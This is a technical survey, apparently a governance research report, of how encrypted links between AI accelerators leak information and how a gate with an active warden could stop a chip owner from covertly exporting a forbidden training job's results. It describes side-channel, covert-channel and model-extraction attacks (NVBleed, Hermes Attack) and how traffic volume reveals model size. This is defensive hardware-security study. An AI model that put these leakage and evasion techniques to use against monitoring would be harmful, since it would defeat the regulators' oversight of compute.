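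### Forming an encrypted cluster

Before the chips can exchange encrypted data, their guarantee processors need to know which devices belong to the cluster. Petrie and Aarne propose seven steps:

1. The operator declares a graph of the cluster, which lists every device by a unique identifier and shows which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and makes a list of the devices it will send to.
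3. It obtains those devices' public keys. In one version it asks an outside governance system, which sends back the keys with a certificate of approval and can set limits on bandwidth or time. In a decentralised version it looks the keys up in a local table, and nobody has to approve anything.
4. It generates a random session key for AES-GCM, a standard cipher with a built-in integrity check, and loads the key into the encryption engine on its outgoing path.
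5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the key into the decryption engines on their incoming paths.

A chip outside the graph may receive packets, but it cannot read them. A regulator could use this to confine a training run to 1,000 approved chips. The version with outside approval also reveals to the governance system when the owner starts a job and how many chips it uses, which some owners would want to keep secret.

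IPsec normally uses separate keys for each pair of devices. Here each sender has one key, which all its recipients share, so that AI chips, which often send the same data to many others, need to encrypt it only once. If 1,000 chips all communicate with one another, the cluster needs 1,000 session keys instead of 999,000. However, an attacker who compromises one recipient can read everything its senders transmit and forge packets from them to the rest of the cluster. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past traffic with a private key, which would expose forgeries but not stop the eavesdropping.

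### What the encryption would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-GCM takes about 75 simple operations per byte. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so encrypting all its NVLink traffic would need

900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of its computing power. By the same method, PCIe traffic would take about 0.5% and memory traffic about 11%.

They offer these figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates. The H100 reaches its top speed only in circuits for multiplying matrices, which are poorly suited to AES. Encryption in software would therefore take a larger share of the chip, while a dedicated encryption circuit would take much less.

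Besides using computing power, encryption can reduce a link's bandwidth and add delay. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, which have NVLink encryption built in, by running the same jobs with the protection on and off. Encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11% to 18%, depending on which part of the chip moved the data. The typical delay for a small write to another chip rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, although in theory AES-GCM adds almost no delay because the hardware can prepare its key stream before the data arrive.

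Training slowed by 10% to 13% in most tests and by 24% in one that used 8-bit numbers. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between chips. Running a trained model was only 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, although throughput in its table fell by 1% to 7.5%.

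Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support. A gate that slowed training as much as NVIDIA's encryption does would need that political support.

### PCIe

The B200's encryption is part of NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server. A gate may have to constrain the customer instead, but confidential computing is the closest existing product and gives a good idea of what would stay readable. The customer's virtual machine and the chip hold the keys. A gate on the cable between them could read only what an eavesdropper could, so it would need the keys too or would have to sit where the data is unencrypted.

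*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways to protect PCIe traffic. In the older one, software encrypts the data and puts it in a shared-memory "bounce buffer", where the other side collects it. In the newer one, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), hardware at each end of the link encrypts the packets directly, but both the processor and the accelerator must support it.

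A PCIe packet is much smaller than an internet packet. *Hermes Attack* (2020), a study of eavesdropping on PCIe, describes a 16-byte header and up to 512 bytes of data. The header includes the memory address the packet concerns. A request to read memory and the reply to it carry the same tag, so an observer can match them and measure the time between them. In its basic form, IDE encrypts the data but leaves the header readable.

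PCIe 6.0 added an option to encrypt part of the header. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Partial Header Encryption In Integrity And Data Encryption For PCIe*, the weakest setting hides 16 bits of the address and the strongest hides 40. An observer can still tell which 256-kilobyte block of memory a request concerns when 16 bits are hidden, but only which four-terabyte block when 40 are, and four terabytes is more than 20 times the memory of a B200. The fields that switches need to route the packet stay readable at every setting.

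IDE also sorts packets into numbered streams, and each packet carries its stream number unencrypted. A device can have up to 256 streams between chosen endpoints, according to the chip-design company Cadence. As with ESP's index, if an owner gives each activity its own stream, an observer can sort the traffic more easily.

Devices at the two ends of a PCIe link also send each other short housekeeping messages. Intel's *Data Link Layer Overview* lists acknowledgements and power management among them, and others grant "credits" for the amount of data the receiver still has room for. IDE works one layer up, on transaction packets, as Siemens' *Data integrity through TLP encryption in PCI Express* describes, so these messages are not encrypted.

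Housekeeping messages go only as far as the next device, unlike the fields that a HAIPE device lets through, so a gate that ends one link and starts another can discard the messages it receives and write its own. But some information still gets across. If equipment on the black side stops granting credits, the gate's memory fills up, and the gate has to stop granting credits to the chip. The chip can detect this delay even though no message crossed the gate.

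### Readable fields in the H100's command queues

With bounce buffers, the untrusted part of the server can see more than packet headers. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to record what an H100 in confidential mode exchanged with a virtual machine. The driver controls the chip by placing commands in a queue in shared memory. The commands were encrypted, but most of the information about the queue was not.

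An observer could follow the queue's read and write positions and see how many blocks each command occupied. When a command occupied more than one block, Gu and colleagues could infer its type with high accuracy. An attacker could also change the positions to make the chip skip, repeat or reorder commands. Timing also leaked information about transfer size, since transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less.

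A queue position is a running count, much like ESP's sequence number. Unlike the routers that read a HAIPE device's plaintext fields, the only legitimate readers of a queue position, the driver and the chip, both have keys. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting this information too. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, and later drivers or chips may behave differently.

### NVLink

NVIDIA has disclosed that NVLink encryption exists but has said very little about how it works. On the H100 generation, the confidential mode for eight chips leaves all NVLink traffic in plaintext because NVIDIA dropped the encryption to improve performance. A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that someone with physical access could read the data, though equipment for tapping a proprietary link may be hard to obtain.

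The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts NVLink among up to eight chips. The links have their own encryption hardware, according to a reply in another thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* One user there could find no public documentation, but another later confirmed that the feature worked on eight B200s with version 590 of the driver. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that the next generation's Vera Rubin NVL72 would encrypt every connection in a 72-chip rack, including all of NVLink. Each Rubin chip has 3,600 gigabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, four times as much as an H100, so a gate built for the H100 would be too slow.

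Neither Nertney and Mandakolathur nor NVIDIA's later post specifies which parts of an NVLink packet stay readable, whether the hardware pads packets, or whether an idle link sends filler. Packets between chips pass through switches, which need a destination for each packet, so each one probably has a readable destination field like the outer address in IPsec. Lengths and timings are probably visible too. An outside body could not verify any of this, or design a censor for it, without NVIDIA's help.

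### Ethernet

On Ethernet, what stays readable depends on where the encryption ends. MACsec encrypts each link separately, and each switch decrypts the traffic it receives, so whoever controls a switch can read everything that passes through it. IPsec can run from one server's network card to another's, which hides the contents from the switches but leaves the outer header readable.

Ultra Ethernet, a newer set of standards for AI clusters, has its own security layer, which also encrypts end to end. Its packets travel through IP networks, so switches still need to read their addresses, priority marks and congestion marks.

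These fields are easier to censor in an AI cluster than in an office network. The declared graph lists every permitted recipient, so the gate can check each address against it. A training job also has few kinds of traffic, so a fixed priority mark would do little harm. Congestion marks are harder to do without, because thousands of chips often send data at the same moment and need a quick signal when a switch is overloaded. As with IPsec, the gate could fix the outgoing value and still let incoming congestion marks through.

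Switches can also send pause frames, which tell a neighbouring device to briefly stop sending one or more classes of traffic. MACsec can leave these frames unencrypted. Like PCIe credits, they go only to the next device, so a gate can respond to them itself, but the resulting delay still reaches the chip.

Encrypting at a higher layer can expose more. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) describes a scheme that leaves each message's number and length in plaintext. That may reveal more than TCP's sequence numbers do, because it shows where one message ends and the next begins. An observer of a training job could read the size of each transfer without adding up packets, though padding can disguise the length.

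Today's confidential computing also conflicts with the network-card retrofit. Petrie and Aarne want the card to be able to read the accelerator's memory directly to check what the chip is doing. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between the network card and the accelerator, so the data have to go through the server's main processor. NVIDIA would probably have to change this before a card could read the accelerator's memory directly in confidential mode.

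### Management controllers, telemetry and error reports

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to restart the machine, update its software and check its condition remotely. It has its own network connection, so its traffic would bypass a gate on PCIe, NVLink and Ethernet. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's chips in confidential mode close every management path that could reach a customer's data and restrict the others to information about the card's health. The chips also disable JTAG, a standard debugging port, and the performance counters that show programmers how busy each part of the chip is.

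An operator who can read a chip's power draw from its health data can still estimate how busy the chip is. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests in confidential mode, a B200 drew 545 watts with 16 requests in progress and 712 watts with 64. A meter on the power cable would provide the same power data without using the management controller.

The chip also exposes control registers, small storage locations that the server can read directly. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the main register area of an H100. Confidential mode reduced the share that returned a non-zero value from about 8% to 0.02%, leaving 1,042 positions. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so it is hard to say whether those positions matter.

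Similarly, when a program tries to use memory it should not, the H100 encrypts the details of the fault before passing them to the driver, but a visible register shows that a new report has arrived. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because such faults are rare. That is reasonable if the attacker is an outside observer, but a program can cause faults on purpose, so someone designing a gate against the chip's owner should not rely on faults being rare.

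The table sets out who needs each readable item and what a censor could do about it.

| Readable item | Who needs it | Closest HAIPE or IPsec field | What a censor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe packet type, length and routing | PCIe switches and the receiving device | Outer IP header | Allow only certain types and lengths |
| PCIe memory address | The receiving device; switches need only the upper part | Outer destination address | Require the strongest header encryption |
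| PCIe stream number | The receiving device | ESP's security parameter index | Allow only one stream |
| PCIe credits and Ethernet pause frames | The neighbouring device | None | Replace them with the gate's own, though delays still get through |
| H100 queue positions and block counts | The driver and the chip | ESP's sequence number and length | Nothing needed if the vendor encrypts them |
| NVLink destination (presumed) | NVLink switches | Outer destination address | Unclear while the format is secret |
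| Ethernet and IP addresses | Network switches | The same | Check them against the declared graph |
| Priority marks | Network switches | The same | Write a fixed value |
| Congestion marks | Switches and the receiving network card | The same | Fix the outgoing value and let marks in |
| Temperature, power and other health data | The data centre's operator | None | Round the readings and send them less often |
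| Notice of a new error report | The driver | ESP's sequence number | Deliver reports at fixed times |

### Switches that compute

Some switches need to read the data as well as the header. In training, each accelerator computes its own adjustments to the model, and every accelerator then needs the total. NVIDIA's NVLink switches can add up the adjustments as they pass through and send the total to every accelerator, using a system NVIDIA calls SHARP.

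A switch cannot correctly add numbers from several chips if they are encrypted with an ordinary cipher such as AES-GCM. AES-GCM combines each number with a secret pad using exclusive-or, which flips some of the number's bits. Suppose one chip encrypts 3 with a pad of 6, and another encrypts 4 with a pad of 1. Both ciphertexts are 5, so the switch gets 10, while the correct total is 7. If the chips had instead sent 2 and 7 with the same pads, the ciphertexts would have been 4 and 6. The switch would again get 10, but the correct total would be 9. Even a recipient who knows both pads cannot tell which total is right. Some special ciphers allow addition, but AES-GCM does not, and its integrity check would reject any packet that the switch had altered.

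The switch must therefore receive plaintext or have the keys. Petrie and Aarne accept this and would make each such switch a full member of the cluster, with its own guarantee processor and enclosure. The switch would decrypt the incoming numbers, add them, and encrypt the total. NVIDIA describes a simpler approach for its H100 systems, in which NVLink traffic is in plaintext and the customer can verify the configuration of the four switches as well as the eight accelerators.

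Copying encrypted data in a switch is easier than adding it, because the switch can send the same ciphertext to many chips without reading it. The chips must all have the sender's key, which the shared keys in encrypted cluster formation would allow. However, Asad and Grunseid report that the B200's confidential mode blocks copying in the switch, known as multicast. This would make sense if each pair of chips had its own key, but they do not give the reason.

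If the switches can't add the data, the chips have to do it themselves, commonly by passing partial sums around a ring. With eight chips, each one then sends 1.75 times the size of its data, compared with about once when the switch does the adding, and the gates have to encrypt the extra traffic. A secure enclosure around the whole rack would avoid this problem, because the NVLink switches would be inside it and could work on plaintext. Only the links that leave the rack would then need a gate.

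## What accelerator traffic reveals about the workload

Suppose an outsider taps the cable beyond a gate and sees only the size, timing and addresses of an accelerator's encrypted packets. A rival company might use these to estimate how large an unreleased model is or how many chips are training it.

### Why training traffic is regular

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the accelerators process a batch of examples and compute gradients, the numbers used to adjust each of the model's parameters. They then combine the gradients and update the model. A link therefore carries a burst of data at close to its full speed, then much less while the chips compute. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of millisecond-scale bursts, while *Routing for Large ML Models* (2025) estimates that one exchange can last seconds. In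 either case, an observer can work out the length of a step from how often the traffic pattern repeats.

The content of each burst depends on how the owner divides the work. In data parallelism, every worker has a full copy of the model and its own share of the examples, and the workers combine their gradients at the end of the step. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. In tensor parallelism, several accelerators split the work of each layer and combine their results several times per layer.

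Avesani and colleagues worked out the traffic for a small model with 12 layers and about 128 million parameters, trained on eight accelerators. The timings are assumed, not measured.

| Method | Data exchanged | Size of each exchange | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | 256 MB | Once per update of the model |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and their gradients | 50 MB | Once in each direction per batch |
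| Tensor parallelism | Activations and their gradients | 50 MB | Every 1.5 to 3 milliseconds |

Tensor parallelism needs about four exchanges per layer for each batch, so an observer who counted 48 bursts during one batch could infer that the model has 12 layers. The size of a pipeline transfer is less informative because it is the product of several factors, which an observer could not separate without other clues. The 50 MB in the table, for example, is 32 text sequences × 1,024 tokens × 768 numbers per token × 2 bytes.

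### Counting bytes to find a model's size

In data parallelism, the workers usually combine their gradients with an operation called all-reduce, which adds up everyone's numbers and gives everyone the total. A common version arranges *N* workers in a ring and splits the gradients into *N* equal parts. In the first phase, each worker sends one part at a time to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After *N* − 1 rounds, every worker holds the finished total for one part. Another *N* − 1 rounds pass the finished parts around the ring. If the gradients take up *M* bytes, each worker sends

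2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *M* bytes per step.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and two-byte gradients, *M* is 140 GB. With eight workers, each one sends

2 × 7/8 × 140 = 245 GB.

Sending 245 GB over one worker's link at 50 GB a second takes about five seconds. An observer who counts 245 GB on that link, after subtracting the packet headers, and sees eight addresses in the ring can calculate the model's size as 245 × 8/14 = 140 GB, or 70 billion parameters at two bytes each.

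An observer who doesn't know the number of workers can still estimate the number of parameters to within a factor of two. The factor 2(*N* − 1)/*N* is 1 for two workers and approaches 2 as the number of workers grows, so 245 GB of traffic corresponds to between 61 and 123 billion parameters. The observer can't learn the parameters' values or the content of the training data from the traffic total.

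The example is simplified, because plain data parallelism requires every worker to hold the whole model. The parameters and gradients alone would take 280 GB here, but an H100 has 80 GB of memory. In practice, each worker would be a group of accelerators, and the observer would have to add up the group's traffic.

### Sharding, compression and overlap

Many owners instead use fully sharded data parallelism, in which each accelerator permanently stores only a slice of the model. Before it can compute with a layer, it must collect that layer's other slices. If it does this once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, and the workers then combine their gradients and keep only their own slices, each worker sends 3(*N* − 1)/*N* × *M* bytes per step. An observer who assumes plain data parallelism will get the wrong answer, as the table shows for the same 70-billion-parameter model and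 eight workers.

| Training method | Each worker sends per step | Size inferred by an observer who assumes plain data parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, two-byte gradients | 245 GB | 70 billion |
| Plain, four-byte gradients | 490 GB | 140 billion |
| Plain, gradients compressed to one byte | 122.5 GB | 35 billion |
| Switches add up the gradients | 140 GB | 40 billion |
| Fully sharded, everything in two bytes | 367.5 GB | 105 billion |

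All these guesses are within a factor of two of the truth, which is close enough to tell a 70-billion-parameter model from one with a trillion, but not from one with 100 billion. Stronger compression would mislead the observer more. For example, workers could send only the largest 1% of their gradients, which would greatly reduce traffic, but the owner would have to check that the model still learned properly.

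Most large training systems start sending some gradients while they are still computing others, which makes the pauses between bursts shorter and harder to find. This overlap doesn't change the number of bytes sent per step, so an observer who can still find the step's length can count them.

Large runs also combine all three kinds of parallelism, so a link may carry several kinds of traffic at once. This mixing does little to hide the model's size when most of the traffic is gradients. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a study of congestion in shared clusters, puts data-parallel traffic on the data-centre network at 7.5 times the pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times for a GPT model. An observer who mistook all the pipeline traffic for gradients would therefore overestimate the Llama model's size by about 13% and the GPT model's by about 3%. Tensor-parallel traffic would add far more, but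 owners usually keep it on the faster links inside a server. Running several unrelated jobs through one encrypted tunnel would probably protect the owner better, since the observer would first have to separate their traffic.

### Reading prompts and generating answers

A trained model produces a different traffic pattern when it answers questions. It processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the answer one token at a time. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026) contrasts the large gradient exchanges of training with the small, frequent exchanges that a model split across several devices must finish before it can generate the next token.

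Suppose a model has 80 layers, represents each token with 8,192 two-byte numbers, and combines results across accelerators twice per layer. Each token accounts for about 16 kilobytes in each exchange. A 1,000-token prompt produces 160 exchanges of about 16 megabytes each. Every token of the answer after the first produces another 160 exchanges of about 16 kilobytes each. An observer could estimate the length of the prompt from the size of the first exchanges, and the length of the answer from the number of small ones.

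This works best with one user. A busy service generates many answers at once, and 50 answers in progress would produce exchanges of about 800 kilobytes. The observer would still learn how busy the service is but would find it harder to follow any one conversation, as with chatbot traffic on the internet.

### Reconstructing training jobs from flow records

Cloud companies already infer a good deal about their customers' training runs without reading the data. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for finding faults on a large training platform. Customers keep the details of their jobs private, so the platform's engineers aren't told which machines are running the same job. The tool uses only flow records from network switches, which give each transfer's start time, duration, size, source, destination and route.

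It works in three stages:

1. It groups accelerators that send data to each other, since accelerators in different jobs have no reason to communicate. Traffic inside a server never reaches the switches, so the tool also uses the platform's map of the cluster to merge groups that occupy the same servers.
2. It divides the traffic between each pair of accelerators into steps by looking for long gaps. If all the transfers in a typical step have the same size, it labels the pair as pipeline traffic; otherwise it labels it as data-parallel. It then corrects mistakes by using the fact that if A shares gradients with B, and B with C, all three belong to the same group.
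3. It treats the end of each data-parallel burst as the end of a training step, and builds a timeline of when each accelerator was communicating and when it was probably computing.

The tool found 19 jobs on a 2,880-accelerator cluster from one minute of records, and the engineers confirmed the result with the jobs' owners. In tests on five jobs with 1,024 accelerators each, it correctly classified every communicating pair, again from one minute of records. Accuracy was 96% without the second-stage correction. Jiang and colleagues compared one job's timeline with a log from the training software and found an error of at most 0.3%.

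This is strong evidence that an outsider could learn the structure of a training run from encrypted traffic. But the outsider would need taps on many links, or access to the switches, and would not have the platform's map. Encryption might also hide where one transfer ends and the next begins, which would make the second stage less reliable. If the owner put a gate around each rack and sent all traffic between each pair of racks through one tunnel, the outsider would see only which racks belonged together.

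The tool identifies the data-parallel groups and the length of each step, which are the main inputs an observer needs for the all-reduce calculation, though it was not designed to estimate the size of a model.

### Spying through a shared NVLink

Someone who cannot tap a cable might instead detect traffic by running a program on a neighbouring accelerator. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) showed that this can work over NVLink. Their spy program repeatedly copied 256 bytes between two GPUs and timed each copy. The copies took longer when another program used the same link. The spy program could also read the driver's performance counters, whose totals included other programs' traffic.

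The researchers used 18 programs as victims, eight that simulated molecules and ten that trained small neural networks, including image classifiers such as AlexNet and ResNet-50. They recorded each program 50 times on a server with eight P100 GPUs and on a rented Google server with eight V100s, then trained classifiers on 80% of the recordings. The table gives the best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Random guessing would score about 6%.

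| GPUs used by the victim | P100 server, timing only | P100 server, timing and counters | Google server, timing only | Google server, timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 92.2% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 95.4% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 90.9% | 73.4% | 85.4% |

Each score is based on only 180 test recordings, so a difference of half a percentage point is about one recording. The spy also only had to choose among 18 programs it already knew, which is much easier than working out the design of an unfamiliar language model. The researchers left the finer details of each network's layers to future work.

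A sender can also use these delays to deliberately send a message. The sender copied data over the link to signal a 1 and stayed idle to signal a 0. This covert channel carried 70.59 kilobits per second with 4.78% of the bits wrong on the Google server, and 60.71 kilobits per second with 1.86% wrong on the P100 server. The formula for a noisy channel gives capacities of about 51 and 53 kilobits per second, so the slower P100 channel was probably at least as useful. These capacities are approximate because the reported error rate also counts missing and extra bits, which the formula does not cover.

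*Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev et al., 2024), a shorter study published the year before by some of the same researchers, reported sending 45.5 kilobits per second between two V100s with 3.22% of the bits wrong. It used 1.25-megabyte copies to signal a 1, while *NVBleed* got its best results with 256-byte copies, which probably explains part of *NVBleed*'s improvement. The earlier study also showed that four molecular simulations produced visibly different delays, but it did not test a classifier. Its main contribution was to show that a spy needs no special privileges or access to counters.

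*NVBleed* demonstrated an information leak between virtual machines on Google's cloud. One virtual machine used the graphics program Blender to draw one of 50 characters, and a spy in another identified the character with an F1 score of 88.6%, compared with about 2% for guessing. The two machines exchanged no data, but an NVLink connected their GPUs, and the spy's counters changed with the first machine's traffic.

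However, the researchers created both virtual machines themselves on one server they rented from Google, so they did not show that one Google customer could spy on another. They assumed that an attacker could get a place on the victim's server, as other researchers had done on Google's cloud. This attack also relied on the counters. NVIDIA has let administrators restrict them since 2019, but a spy who controls a virtual machine may be able to install an older driver.

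Encrypting the link would not have stopped any of these attacks, because the spy never read the victim's data. NVIDIA's confidential mode disables performance counters, which should remove that source of leakage, but the delays would remain wherever two customers' traffic shared a link. Both servers had old GPUs joined by direct links, while current servers use switches and may behave differently. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), which measures confidential computing across several B300 GPUs, explains that each customer on such a system gets a separate partition of a shared set of NVLink switches. An attacker would first have to find a part of the switches that the partitions still share.

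An outsider with a tap would see the victim's packets directly and would not need the delays. *NVBleed* reports that, in experiments with the two older generations of NVLink, packets carried 32 to 256 bytes of data, in steps of 32. There are therefore only eight possible lengths, and a large transfer consists almost entirely of full packets. The 245 GB in the earlier example would take about 957 million full packets, so the observer would learn much more from the number of packets than from their lengths.

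### Other shared parts of a server

Accelerators without NVLink can still affect each other through the server's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a spy program on one GPU that timed reads from its own part of that memory. The reads slowed down when a language model on another GPU wrote to main memory, and the delay depended mainly on how many different pages the model used. At a constant 4 gigabytes a second, the reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer when the writes were spread over a large area than when they reused a small one.

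The slowdown lasted as long as the model was generating an answer, so the spy could rank answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. If a model's refusals were shorter than its other answers, the spy could also tell them apart with up to 95.5% accuracy. But the full attack failed for about a third of newly started models, because the spy could not tell where one answer ended and the next began. The attack also needed a model that constantly moved data to main memory. A common commercial setup, which sends data in short bursts, did not leak measurably.

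*PAGE404* (2026) describes a similar attack on systems that automatically move pages of memory between a processor and a GPU. A spy in a separate partition of the same GPU could estimate how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. In *IOTLB-SC*, Tiemann, Weissman and colleagues (2023) used a programmable card to detect when another device on the same server accessed a shared cache of memory addresses.

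These attacks all require the attacker to share the victim's server, so an owner who doesn't share servers can avoid them. Link encryption would not directly stop them, because they measure contention for shared hardware. It might accidentally weaken Song and colleagues' attack, because the older kind of PCIe encryption passes data through reusable buffers, and the attack is poor at detecting writes to a small, reused area.

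### Model structure from memory and bus patterns

Before large language models were common, researchers had worked out how to recover a network's design from memory traffic. According to *SparseLock* (2023), Hua and colleagues wrote equations that relate the volume and pattern of an accelerator's memory traffic to the dimensions of each layer. Suppose a layer turns 1,000 numbers into 500 and has a weight for every pair of input and output. With two-byte numbers, the chip reads one megabyte of weights and writes one kilobyte of results. An observer can work out both dimensions from these two totals, even if all the data are encrypted.

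GPUs are harder to analyse because they may break one layer into dozens of small programs. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) applies a method from speech recognition to this problem. The attacker monitors both the PCIe link and the GPU's memory bus. PCIe traffic shows when each program starts and finishes, and the memory bus shows the address, time and direction of each access. The researchers misidentified about 30% of the programs when they considered each one separately. They made fewer errors when they also considered which layers usually follow each other, much as a listener uses the rest of a sentence to guess an unclear word.

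With the recovered design, the researchers could build a similar network and use it to find images that fooled the original. This raised their success rate from between 14.6% and 25.5% to 75.9%. They note that the attack needs only addresses, not data, so ordinary encryption would not stop it. Hiding the addresses would help, but the traffic's volume and timing would still leak.

This would be much harder on a modern AI accelerator. The H100's memory is inside the same package as the chip, where tapping it could destroy both. Gu and colleagues also note that encrypting PCIe traffic makes this sort of analysis harder. A PCIe tap alone would still show the size and timing of transfers, but would miss most of the memory accesses that Hu and colleagues relied on. If the owner or a regulator put a gate between the chip and its memory, the leakage would return on any connection beyond the gate.

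*Hermes Attack* shows how much more an attacker can get from an unencrypted link. The attack used a PCIe analyser to record the traffic while an image-recognition model classified one image, then reconstructed the entire model, including every parameter, from the recording. Reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes, and the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals. The attack depends on reading the data themselves, so link encryption would have stopped it.

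| Study | What the attacker needs | Would link encryption stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Flow records and a map of the cluster | No, if addresses stay readable |
| *NVBleed*, timing | A program on a GPU that shares the victim's NVLink | No |
| *NVBleed*, counters | Access to performance counters on a connected GPU | No, but confidential mode disables the counters |
| Song and colleagues | A program on another GPU in the same server | No, though it might weaken the signal |
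| *PAGE404* | A program on the same GPU | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Taps on PCIe and the memory bus | Only partly, because addresses, volume and timing can still leak |
| *Hermes Attack* | A tap on PCIe | Yes |

### The missing test on an encrypted link

None of these researchers tapped an encrypted NVLink or PCIe cable and tried to identify the workload from its traffic. If NVLink's encryption padded every packet and filled all idle time, which NVIDIA has not ruled out, an observer could not count the useful bytes. But constant filler would use a lot of power, and NVIDIA would probably advertise such a feature.

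The closest evidence comes from software that recorded the encrypted exchange between a processor and its GPU. Gu and colleagues found leaks in the H100's command queues, but they tested only one chip and did not try to identify a model. Asad and Grunseid recorded 8.44 gibibytes of encrypted data leaving a B200 in 17,505 pieces of about 517 kilobytes each, which matches the size of the buffer. The size of each piece therefore reveals little about a large transfer, but an observer can work out the total size by counting the pieces.

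Encrypted wireless links provide better evidence. In federated learning, separate devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. For *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted Wi-Fi traffic from two laptops and a small AI computer as the devices trained various neural networks this way. A classifier using about five minutes of packet sizes and times distinguished two broad families of neural networks with an F1 score above 98%. The score fell to at most 91% when the traffic could also come from networks outside those families.

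These networks were tiny compared with modern language models, and a Wi-Fi connection is much slower than NVLink. *FLINT* (2026), a similar study of 5G signals, found that coarse traffic statistics were not enough to distinguish modern families of models, but more detailed features of the signal were. The same limit would apply to the all-reduce calculation, because two models with 70 billion parameters would each send 245 GB per step even if their designs were very different.

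## What a chip's owner could signal through a gate, and how to limit it

If a treaty or a regulator restricts what an owner may do with AI accelerators, the owner is the untrusted sender. The owner might secretly run a forbidden job alongside permitted ones, such as answering customers' questions, and would then have to get the results out of the data centre. A gate can make getting them out very slow or very risky.

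Cankaya and colleagues' Secure Gateway Device is a detailed design for such a gate. It includes an active warden, a device that rewrites free header fields and re-times packets to destroy covert channels. Rushby's censor only passes or blocks a header, so it needs a rule for deciding whether a value is legitimate. An active warden doesn't need that rule because it replaces the value either way.

### One packet through the Secure Gateway Device

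Cankaya and colleagues put their device at the edge of the data centre, on the links between its internal network and the outside world, rather than on PCIe, NVLink or any of the chips' own links. A front-end gateway usually removes the internet encryption from incoming traffic and adds it to outgoing traffic, and the device sits just inside that gateway so that it can handle plaintext.

Suppose a server sends out part of a chatbot's answer. The packet goes through the device as follows:

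1. Before the packet arrives, the owner and the inspector jointly produce a stock of random numbers.
2. The active warden sets the packet's padding to zero. Where a field has to be unpredictable, such as a port number or TCP's initial sequence number, the warden overwrites it with the next random number from the stock.
3. The warden holds the packet in a buffer, for example for 10 milliseconds, and releases it on a fixed schedule. It converts the incoming light to digital data and sends fresh light, which also removes any signal in the light's colour or polarisation.
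4. A processor computes a hash of the payload, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and sends only this hash to the inspector. The packet continues to the customer.

The inspector can later pick some of the hashes at random and ask the owner for the matching data. The owner sends the data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result without showing the data to the inspector. If the owner has misreported one record in every 1,000, a random check of 3,000 records has a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre.

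Rewriting a header takes extra work because the two computers must still be able to communicate. If the warden changes the initial sequence number of a TCP connection, it must shift every later sequence number by the same amount and shift the acknowledgements back. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

### Random numbers that neither side controls

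The random numbers could carry a message out of the data centre if the owner supplied them. If the inspector supplied them, they could carry the owner's secrets to the inspector or help someone hijack the owner's connections. The two sides therefore use a coin-flip protocol. Each picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, both sides reveal their numbers and combine them with exclusive-or. If the owner picked 1011 and the inspector picked 0110, the result is 1101.

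The result is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random, and the hashes stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. But the side that reveals its number second learns the result first. It could fake a fault whenever it disliked the result, so the two sides would need to limit how many faults they tolerate.

### How each side checks the device

The owner and the inspector would each distrust a processor the other supplied. Cankaya and colleagues avoid needing a processor that both sides trust by using passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that a second receiver gets a copy of the signal. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together, with no software or transistors to tamper with. Both sides use splitters to watch the warden's output and check that the warden used the right random numbers.

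The owner also gets a copy of everything that goes to the inspector and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the device sent nothing else. The timing of the hashes could still carry a message to the inspector, so the owner controls a second stage that re-times them. Another splitter lets the inspector's hash processor check that this stage has not altered the hashes.

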